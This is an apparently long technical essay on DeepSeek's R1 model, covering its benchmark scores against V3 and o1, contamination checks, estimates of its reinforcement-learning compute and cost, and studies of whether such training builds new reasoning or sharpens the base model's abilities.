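SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. V3 answered 24.9 percent correctly, R1 30.1 percent and o1 47.0 percent, so R1 closed only about a quarter of the gap. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model without o1's reasoning training, scored 38.2 percent on SimpleQA but only 9.3 percent on AIME. Factual recall seems to depend mainly on what a model learned in pretraining, and practice at solving problems adds little to it. On a Chinese version of the test, R1 scored 63.7 percent, below V3's 68.0 percent. DeepSeek attributes this to safety training,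 which made R1 refuse some questions, and says R1 would otherwise have scored above 70 percent.

The gains in practical software work were also modest. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests whether a model can edit code in several programming languages, V3 scored 49.6 percent, R1 53.3 and o1 61.7. R1-Zero scored only 12.2 percent, perhaps because the test requires changes in a strict format and R1-Zero was poor at following such instructions. DeepSeek says it had very little reinforcement-learning data for software engineering and expected the next version to do better.

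Writing and general conversation have no answer that a program can check. On AlpacaEval 2.0, R1-Zero was far below V3's 70.0 percent, and R1 overtook V3 only in its last stage, when DeepSeek added learned reward models. The judging model received only R1's final summary, so long reasoning could not affect the score. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. These results show that R1 was a good general assistant, but not that training on mathematics and code improves writing.

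### Contamination and newer problems

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training text included the questions or discussions of them. This is called contamination, and it is a real possibility for R1 because V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024, several months after the AIME 2024 papers appeared online with solutions.

DeepSeek tried to prevent contamination by deleting any training passage that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. The mathematics problems for post-training all came from competitions before 2023 and went through the same filter. But this kind of filter misses paraphrases, and DeepSeek acknowledges that benchmarks published before 2024 may be contaminated. In the first table, these are MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

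Both R1 and V3 started from V3-Base, so contamination in pretraining would have helped both and cannot easily explain the difference between them. It could still have exaggerated that difference if reinforcement learning made R1 better at retrieving solutions it had already seen. Newer problems are the best check, and DeepSeek tested the models on the AMC 12 of November 2024, an earlier round of the same competition, and on a 15-problem AIME paper from February 2025, after R1's release.

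| Contest | Human participants | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12, 2024 (out of 150) | 61.7 | 98.3 | 143.7 | 141.0 |
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.2 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| AMC score + 10 × AIME score | 123.7 | 131.3 | 256.7 | 261.0 |

A student needed a combined score of 251.5 to qualify for the national olympiad, and both reasoning models passed that mark. V3's score fell from 39% on AIME 2024 to 22% on AIME 2025, while R1's fell from 80% to 75%, so R1's lead grew from 41 to 53 percentage points. If R1's gain had come from remembered solutions, that lead should have shrunk. These are DeepSeek's own results on a short exam, and R1 and o1 differ by less than one problem. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute much of R1's mathematical ability to contamination.

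### Independent tests

The ARC Prize Foundation's test, ARC-AGI-1, is much further from R1's training. In each task, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. To limit contamination, the foundation reports leading scores only on unpublished tasks.

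ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives these results, with the average number of tokens and the average cost for each task:

| Model | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |

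GPT-4o scored 5 percent, so R1's ability to reason extends to puzzles unlike its training problems. But the claim of parity with o1 is less well supported here. With answers of about the same length, o1 was 5 points ahead, and with more tokens it scored more than twice as high as R1. R1-Zero used nearly as many tokens as o1 at medium effort and got less than half its score, so letting a model write more is not enough to close the gap. R1 cost about a seventh as much as o1 at low effort, but these prices include each company's margin, and OpenAI has not said how much compute o1 uses per token.

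Later in 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, published a broader evaluation. It ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

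This evaluation does not show how R1 compared with o1, because it included GPT-5, a later model, but not o1. The Commerce Secretary also presented the results as proof of American dominance, which is a reason to look at the scores rather than the announcement. Still, the weakness in software engineering fits DeepSeek's own figures for R1.

Both R1 and o1 are now far behind the best models. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, published by NIST, DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond and 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified. R1 had scored 71.5 and 49.2 percent on the same benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests.

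### Longer answers and their compute

R1 also uses much more compute than V3 to answer a hard question. R1-Zero's answers to its training questions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during reinforcement learning. Much of the added text was checking and reconsidering. DeepSeek counted ten words that often mark such passages, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

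The finished R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. It uses fewer than 100 for a sum like 1 + 1. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, its reasoning averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simplest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 solved 61.8 percent of these problems, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with answers averaging 711 tokens.

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter shows what this means for a model of R1's size. A short answer of 500 tokens, such as a chat model might give, takes

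500 × 74 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP,

and a reasoning answer of 9,000 tokens takes

9,000 × 74 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10^14 FLOP.

The longer answer takes 18 times as much compute, or somewhat more if attention is included. R1 would still have to write about 5 billion such answers to match the compute of V3's pretraining. But whoever runs the model has to supply this extra compute, and figures for training compute don't include it.

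R1 is fairly natural to compare with o1, since both write long chains of reasoning, but comparing it with V3 mixes two changes, because R1 has had more training and also uses more computation on each question. ARC Prize raised this problem in 2024, when it found that o1-preview was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC Prize's public tasks but took about ten times as long. It argued that accuracy alone was no longer enough to compare two systems.

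### Giving V3 the same compute

One way to make the comparison fairer is majority voting, in which V3 answers each question many times and its most common answer is used. V3 could write 18 answers of 500 tokens each with the tokens in one 9,000-token answer from R1.

Voting helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose it gets a problem right 30 percent of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5 percent of the time. A single attempt usually fails, but a vote among enough attempts almost always succeeds. If one wrong answer instead comes up 40 percent of the time, the vote will usually pick it, and more attempts make that more likely. Voting also cannot combine partial progress, because each attempt starts from scratch, whereas within one long answer R1 can notice an error and try another method.

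DeepSeek did not publish a voting result for V3, but it did for several other models on AIME 2024:

| Model | One answer (%) | Vote among 64 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on R1's examples | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 80.0 | 16.4 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the models most like V3, because neither had R1's type of reasoning training. If V3 gained 4 to 11 points, as they did, it would reach 43 to 50 percent, and R1 would keep about three quarters or more of its 41-point lead. V3 might gain more, because it starts from a higher score and has learned from an R1-series model. The largest gain DeepSeek reported, for the fine-tuned Llama model, would take V3 to about 69 percent, still 11 points below R1's single-answer score.

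These estimates favor V3, since 64 of its answers would probably take more compute than one from R1. On the 366 competition problems, DeepSeek tried voting among 16 answers from GPT-4o, which used more tokens than R1's single answer but barely improved GPT-4o's score. So most of R1's gain in mathematics would probably remain at equal inference compute, although measuring how much would require a direct test with V3.

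Repeated sampling can help more when a program can check whether an attempt is correct, as prepared tests can for code. One correct attempt is then enough, even if all the others give the same wrong answer.

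## The compute spent on R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper reported R1's scores but not the compute or money spent on training it. The company published both in September, as GPU-hours and dollars, in the supplement to the Nature article. It gave no total in FLOP, but readers can estimate one from the chips' speed or from the number of tokens the model generated. Together, the two methods suggest that R1 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3 but only about 1 percent as many operations.

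### The disclosed hours and dollars

Guo and colleagues divide the cost into three items, priced at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Item | H800 chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

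The figures are consistent with each other, since 512 × 198 is 101,376 and 512 × 80 is 40,960. The total is 5.3 percent of the 2.79 million GPU-hours for V3.

More than two thirds of the GPU-hours went to R1-Zero. They belong in the total because R1-Zero generated most of the raw material for R1's cold start. A developer who already had such examples could skip that run and use only the remaining 46,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.7 percent of the total for V3's pretraining.

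The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts V3's own post-training at 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2 percent of the whole training run, so R1 and R1-Zero together took almost 30 times as much. The V3 figure almost certainly excludes the training of the R1-series model that V3's post-training drew on, so it slightly understates the compute involved.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

If every chip had run at its 16-bit (BF16) peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for every hour, the total would have been

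147,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 16 percent of V3's pretraining. No real workload comes close to the peak, so this is a ceiling.

If DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) for R1, as it partly did for V3, the ceiling doubles to about 10^24 FLOP. But in practice, each chip ran at about 340 trillion FLOP per second during V3's pretraining, as estimated with the rule of 6. Zhao and colleagues, who include attention, measured 385 trillion, or 39 percent of the 16-bit peak. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to have run faster, because it includes so much generation.

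| Assumed speed for all 147,000 GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 1.0 × 10^24 | 32% |
| BF16 peak | 5.2 × 10^23 | 16% |
| Same speed as V3's pretraining | 1.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| 20% of BF16 peak | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3% |
| 5% of BF16 peak | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.8% |

The third row is the realistic maximum. Someone who knew only the hours might guess 20 percent utilization, a little over half of what pretraining achieved, and get 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's disclosure neither supports nor rules out that guess, but it can be checked against the token count, at least for R1-Zero, which would account for 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP of the total.

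### Counting R1-Zero's tokens

Most of the numbers for a token count are in *DeepSeek-R1*: R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each. The average length of a rollout is missing. Assuming 8,000 tokens, and 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token (2 to generate it and 6 to train on it), the total is

10,400 × 512 × 8,000 × 8 × 37 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is 0.4 percent of V3's pretraining, and less than a fifth of what the 20 percent guess implies for R1-Zero.

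An average of 8,000 tokens per answer is more likely too high than too low. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written soon after the model's release, puts the average over the first 8,000 steps at about 4,000, based on DeepSeek's chart of answer lengths. Answer length jumped at step 8,200, but the last 2,400 steps would still have to average about 21,000 tokens for the whole run to average 8,000.

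The figure of 8 FLOP per active parameter, on the other hand, is too low. It leaves out the reference model's pass over each finished answer for the KL penalty, which takes another 2 FLOP per active parameter. It also leaves out attention, which matters more for V3 than for most models. V3 stores information about earlier tokens in compressed form, which saves memory but takes extra arithmetic during generation. According to Epoch AI, attention in V3 takes as much computation as the weights once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one, compared with around 50,000 in Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta.

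In an 8,000-token answer, the average token has 4,000 tokens before it, so attention adds about 80 percent to the computation for generation. Attention takes less in the training pass, where the software can unpack the compressed data once for the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues' figure for training on 4,096-token passages is 28 billion FLOP per token above the rule of 6. Most of that is presumably attention, and it should roughly double at 8,000 tokens. The full count per token, in billions of FLOP, is then approximately:

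| Work on each token | Weights | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | 74 | 59 |
| Reference model's pass | 74 | 18 |
| Training pass | 222 | 55 |
| Total | 370 | 132 |

Multiplying 502 billion FLOP per token by the run's 43 billion tokens gives 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because attention compute grows with the square of an answer's length, so a few very long answers add a lot even if the average length stays the same. If the standard deviation of answer lengths equals their average, attention compute doubles and the total becomes 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

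The average length remains the largest uncertainty:

| Average answer (tokens) | Weights only, 8 FLOP per parameter | With reference pass and attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.3 × 10^21 (0.2%) | 9.3 × 10^21 (0.3%) |
| 8,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 (0.4%) | 2.1 × 10^22 (0.7%) |
| 16,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 (0.8%) | 5.4 × 10^22 (1.6%) |

R1-Zero's answers would have had to average 15,000 to 20,000 tokens over the whole run for the chips to reach 20 percent utilization. DeepSeek describes the answers as growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so 20 percent is almost certainly too high. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the chips achieved about 6 percent of their 16-bit peak with everything included, or 3.5 percent counting only the 8 FLOP.

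### Whether the published settings fit together

The token count depends on the number of steps, which is inconsistent with DeepSeek's other figures for the data. If the run made 1.6 passes through 80,000 reasoning questions, it would have had only 4,000 steps, and the estimate would fall by a factor of 2.6. The number of steps is the most trustworthy of the three figures, because DeepSeek's charts show R1-Zero training past step 10,000 and the length limit changed at step 8,200.

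The paper's caption to the training charts defines a step as a single update of the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, and mistaking each such batch for one step would multiply the rollout count by 16, a more serious error than a misreading in the other direction. The run's hours also rule out this reading. With 8,192 answers of 8,000 tokens per step, each chip would have had to handle almost 1,900 tokens per second, including generation, the reference pass and training. In V3's pretraining, each chip handled about 1,540 tokens per second while doing only training.

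The remaining settings agree. At 16 steps per round of generation, the 10,400 steps make exactly 650 rounds.

### Why generation leaves chips underused

Each chip handled an average of only 117 tokens per second, based on 43 billion tokens in 101,000 GPU-hours. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on a rival Chinese computing system, reports that DeepSeek's public service generates 1,850 tokens per second on each H800 chip. At that speed, generating R1-Zero's answers would have taken about 6,400 GPU-hours. The training passes would have taken another 7,700 at the speed of V3's pretraining, and the reference passes about 2,600. The total is under 17,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the number DeepSeek reported.

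Even the public service uses little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. At 74 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention, generating 1,850 tokens per second uses 14 percent of a chip's 16-bit peak. The chip does only two operations per token with each weight it reads, so reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic unless many answers share them. Pretraining avoids this problem by processing thousands of tokens of known text at once, but in generation each answer supplies one token at a time, so the operator needs many answers in progress. A mixture-of-experts model needs even more, since each of V3's 256 selectable experts handles only about one token in 32.

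Large batches use chips more efficiently but make each answer slower. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a regularly updated set of measurements from a chip-industry research firm, shows how large this trade-off is. When each user had to receive 50 tokens per second, throughput was 74 tokens per second per chip. The highest throughput in any configuration was 1,376 tokens per second per chip. Counting only those tokens, these rates are 0.6 percent and 10 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, respectively.

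R1-Zero's training was closer to the fast and wasteful end. Spreading 8,192 answers over 512 chips gives each chip 16 answers. If each answer grew by 50 tokens per second, about the speed Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek's own service, a chip would generate 800 tokens per second, or 6 percent of its peak. That rate would hold only at the start of a round, because the chips have less to do as answers finish. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 8,000 tokens takes under three minutes.

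The longest answers decide when the next phase can begin, and extra chips do little to speed them up. V3's experts sit on different chips, so each token has to travel between chips in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the time this takes on DeepSeek's network:

2 × 121 microseconds × 61 layers ≈ 14.8 milliseconds per token.

This limits a single answer to 67 tokens per second, even if the computation takes no time. DeepSeek's software for R1-Zero predicted a second token ahead, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast because V3's predictions are right 80 to 90 percent of the time.

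By a rough calculation, waiting for the longest answer in each round could account for 143 of the run's 198 hours. This assumes that at least one of the 8,192 answers in each of the 650 rounds ran to the length limit, which is plausible because models sometimes repeat themselves until the software stops them. One such answer per round adds up to about 26 million tokens, which the model has to write one after another, and the estimate assumes it writes 50 tokens per second. All 512 chips count towards the total during that time. Adding the training and reference passes brings the sum to about 84,000 GPU-hours. Moving models in and out of memory between phases, and other delays, could explain the remaining 18,000.

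The generation speed in this calculation is a guess. Speculative decoding would shorten the generation time, and very long answers would lengthen it. But the calculation shows that the hours DeepSeek reported and the low token count can both be right.

### An estimate for all of R1's training

The count so far covers only R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not publish the total number of reinforcement-learning steps for R1, but its GPU-hours give a rough estimate. R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, including about 2,000 for fine-tuning. If its two reinforcement-learning stages ran at R1-Zero's pace of just under 10 GPU-hours per step, they would have taken about 4,000 steps in total. If R1's answers were also the same average length as R1-Zero's, those steps would have taken about 0.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

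The fine-tuning itself took little compute, about 0.3 × 10^22 FLOP for two to three passes over 4.3 billion tokens. Creating the examples took a similar amount, if the 5,000 GPU-hours went into generation at the speed of DeepSeek's public service. Those hours would have produced 33 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as the finished set contains. That ratio is plausible because DeepSeek sampled several answers per question and discarded the wrong ones.

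Adding R1-Zero's 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP gives roughly 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for everything in DeepSeek's list, or 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute. The share would be about 0.6 percent with an average length of 4,000 tokens and about 2.5 percent with 16,000. The estimate based on 20 percent utilization is just above this range.

### Epoch AI's estimate before the disclosure

Before DeepSeek published its settings, the best public estimate was much higher. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, put the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly 50 times the simple token count above. In May 2025 Epoch AI repeated the figure, describing it as about 20 percent of the cost of V3's pretraining. Erdil used the same kind of calculation with these inputs:

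| | Epoch AI, January 2025 | With DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 8,000 (assumed) |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion |
| FLOP per active parameter per token | 8 | 8 |
| Total FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The number of rollouts per step accounts for the whole difference. The January paper did not give it, so Erdil took the settings from *DeepSeekMath*, reading them as 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each, or 65,536 rollouts per step. DeepSeek later reported a batch size of 512 rollouts for R1-Zero, which is 1/128 of Erdil's figure. If the 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath* also counted rollouts, Erdil's figure was 64 times too high even for the older model. On the assumptions used here, the other two inputs were too low by a combined factor of 2.6, which offset a little of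 the error. Erdil had named the batch size as the largest source of uncertainty.

The two columns use 8 FLOP for different reasons. Erdil doubled the usual 2 FLOP for generation to allow for attention, then added 4 for the backward pass. His count omits the forward pass that normally comes before the backward pass in training. DeepSeek's training module has to repeat this forward pass because a separate program generates the answers and does not keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

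Erdil's estimate was much closer in dollars. It put all of R1's additional training at about $1 million, 3.4 times the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed. To convert FLOP into dollars, Erdil assumed that reinforcement learning used chips about as efficiently as pretraining did. It used them much less efficiently, so each operation cost more than assumed, and this error offset most of the overestimate of the number of tokens.

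Erdil estimated that reinforcement learning would have cost as much as pretraining only if utilization had fallen to about 5 percent, which Erdil called unrealistic. R1-Zero's utilization, measured against the same assumed peak, was probably between 2 and 5 percent. Erdil was still right that reinforcement learning was much cheaper than pretraining, because it used so few tokens.

### What the two famous figures cover

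News coverage has attached two prices to R1. The $5.6 million that drew attention in January 2025 is the cost of training V3. The $294,000 is the cost of the steps that came after V3-Base. Neither is the cost of making R1 from nothing. For that, the two have to be added, minus the $10,000 that DeepSeek spent on turning V3-Base into a chat model:

$5.57 million + $0.29 million ≈ $5.9 million.

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $82,000. The rest of the $294,000 paid for R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. The headline figure excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

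Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Erdil found this implausible for V3, since the reported hours are what a model of that size should need, and if anything a little high. The token count supports the same conclusion for R1. DeepSeek reported several times as many GPU-hours as the training would have needed on efficiently used chips, while one would expect a company hiding some of its costs to report too few.

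### What the disclosed cost leaves out

Both figures cover only final training runs. The supplement on R1 also describes a good deal of work beyond the three items it prices.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. The failed attempts at scoring individual steps and at tree search also used compute that the table does not list. The table includes only H800 hours, but some of the preparation ran on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model.

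One of these experiments may have been nearly as large as the R1-Zero run. To find out whether a smaller model could learn to reason without R1's examples, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps with the same batch size. Each token passes through all 32 billion parameters, almost as many as the 37 billion that are active in V3. If the answers also averaged 8,000 tokens, the run took

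10,000 × 512 × 8,000 × 8 × 32 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP,

compared with 1.3 × 10^22 for R1-Zero on the same basis.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models on R1's examples and released them alongside it. The six models total about 130 billion parameters, and two to three passes over the examples would have taken 0.7 to 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Leaving them out of R1's cost is reasonable because they are separate products, but including them and the Qwen experiment could double the FLOP counted for reinforcement learning.

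*How DeepSeek Did It* notes that the $5.6 million for V3 also excludes salaries and data costs. The $294,000 covers only GPU time, so it leaves out pay for the annotators who worked on R1's cold-start examples.

The $294,000 includes the cost of hardware only as rent. It is what a customer would pay to rent such chips for 147,000 hours at $2 per hour. That price covers a share of what a chip costs to buy and run, but only for the hours in the table, and DeepSeek had to have the chips available for the rest of the year too. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. This outside estimate does not contradict the $294,000 because it covers owning the chips for all of DeepSeek's research and services.

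## What the base model contributed to the gain

R1's extra training took about 1 percent as much computation as V3's pretraining, yet R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024. One explanation is that V3-Base could already solve most of these problems, but only once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it solve them reliably. Researchers call this elicitation or sharpening. The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning built new abilities, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and became far stronger than any human player.

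How to interpret the compute figures depends on whether reinforcement learning builds new abilities or only makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable. If it only improves reliability, most of the reasoning ability came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning should stop helping once the model reliably solves everything it could already solve occasionally. That limit doesn't apply if the training builds new abilities.

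According to the supplement to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, V3-Base was pretrained on so much mathematics and code that it could produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then found and strengthened the good ones. But the paper also describes R1-Zero as developing advanced problem-solving strategies on its own.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

To test the two explanations, researchers need to know what a model can do occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

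pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96 percent.

| Chance per attempt | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They work out how often k attempts picked from the n would all be wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 56 contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

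Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves 80 of them in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 72 percent, but its pass@k cannot exceed 80 percent, and the base model overtakes it at 32 attempts.

GRPO would tend to produce this pattern because a group of 16 wrong rollouts gives no training signal. As the table shows, a question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a useful group only 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a question it solves once in 20. Most of the training signal therefore comes from questions the model can already sometimes solve.

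### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images, where most of the starting models were instruction-tuned.

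The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and image problems showed the same trend. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed something similar in 2024 while developing GRPO for *DeepSeekMath*.

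Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from that collection and on MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
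| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. After that, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH problems rose by only 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4. The early results show no general loss in pass@256, since three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left it slightly above the base model's on these problems. The table also shows that the trained model's pass@1 was still some 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so there was room for further sharpening.

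On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to give.

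These results fit the sharpening view well, but the experiments were much smaller than R1's training. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the 450-step run used about 460,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A direct test would compare the pass@k of V3-Base and R1-Zero at large k. DeepSeek reports that R1's pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 90 percent, or 27 of the 30 problems, but gives no matching figure for V3-Base.

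### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k may overstate the ability of base models because a correct final answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. A model's guesses aren't random, and a partial solution can narrow the options considerably.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought". They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of an updated R1 judged each one several times.

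The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model needed only a few attempts to solve most problems properly. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

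Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent of the time. If a fifth of the model's attempts are sound, the average score is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 = +1.5, and faulty ones (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44 = −0.4. GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though no program checks the reasoning. This argument is still compatible with sharpening, because it assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time.

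One weakness of this study is its judge, which could have misjudged the base model's less orderly solutions. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest the opposite result. They removed AIME 2024 problems that a model could easily guess, then read the solutions that reached correct answers on the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The sample is very small and comes from a 7-billion-parameter model. But guessing cannot explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

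### Longer and more selective training

The base models may also have had an advantage because researchers stopped training too early or used too narrow a range of problems. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) made this argument and trained a model for longer. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, which reported better pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. In Yue and colleagues' runs, however, the losses grew with training, which suggests that extra steps alone are not enough.

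*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) directly tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can solve anything new. It tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during ordinary training, including some on a benchmark that was held out of training. But the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so comparing total pass@256 scores would miss the new successes.

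Some of these successes could be luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so with another 256 attempts it would solve about 23 percent of such problems without any training. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the results of a second experiment. The researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's score.

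*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that the base model could solve and the trained model no longer can. It recommends that developers report these problems, because an improvement in pass@1 does not reveal them. The paper's training method did better than ordinary training mostly by keeping such problems solvable. These losses matter in practice because repeated attempts are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally.

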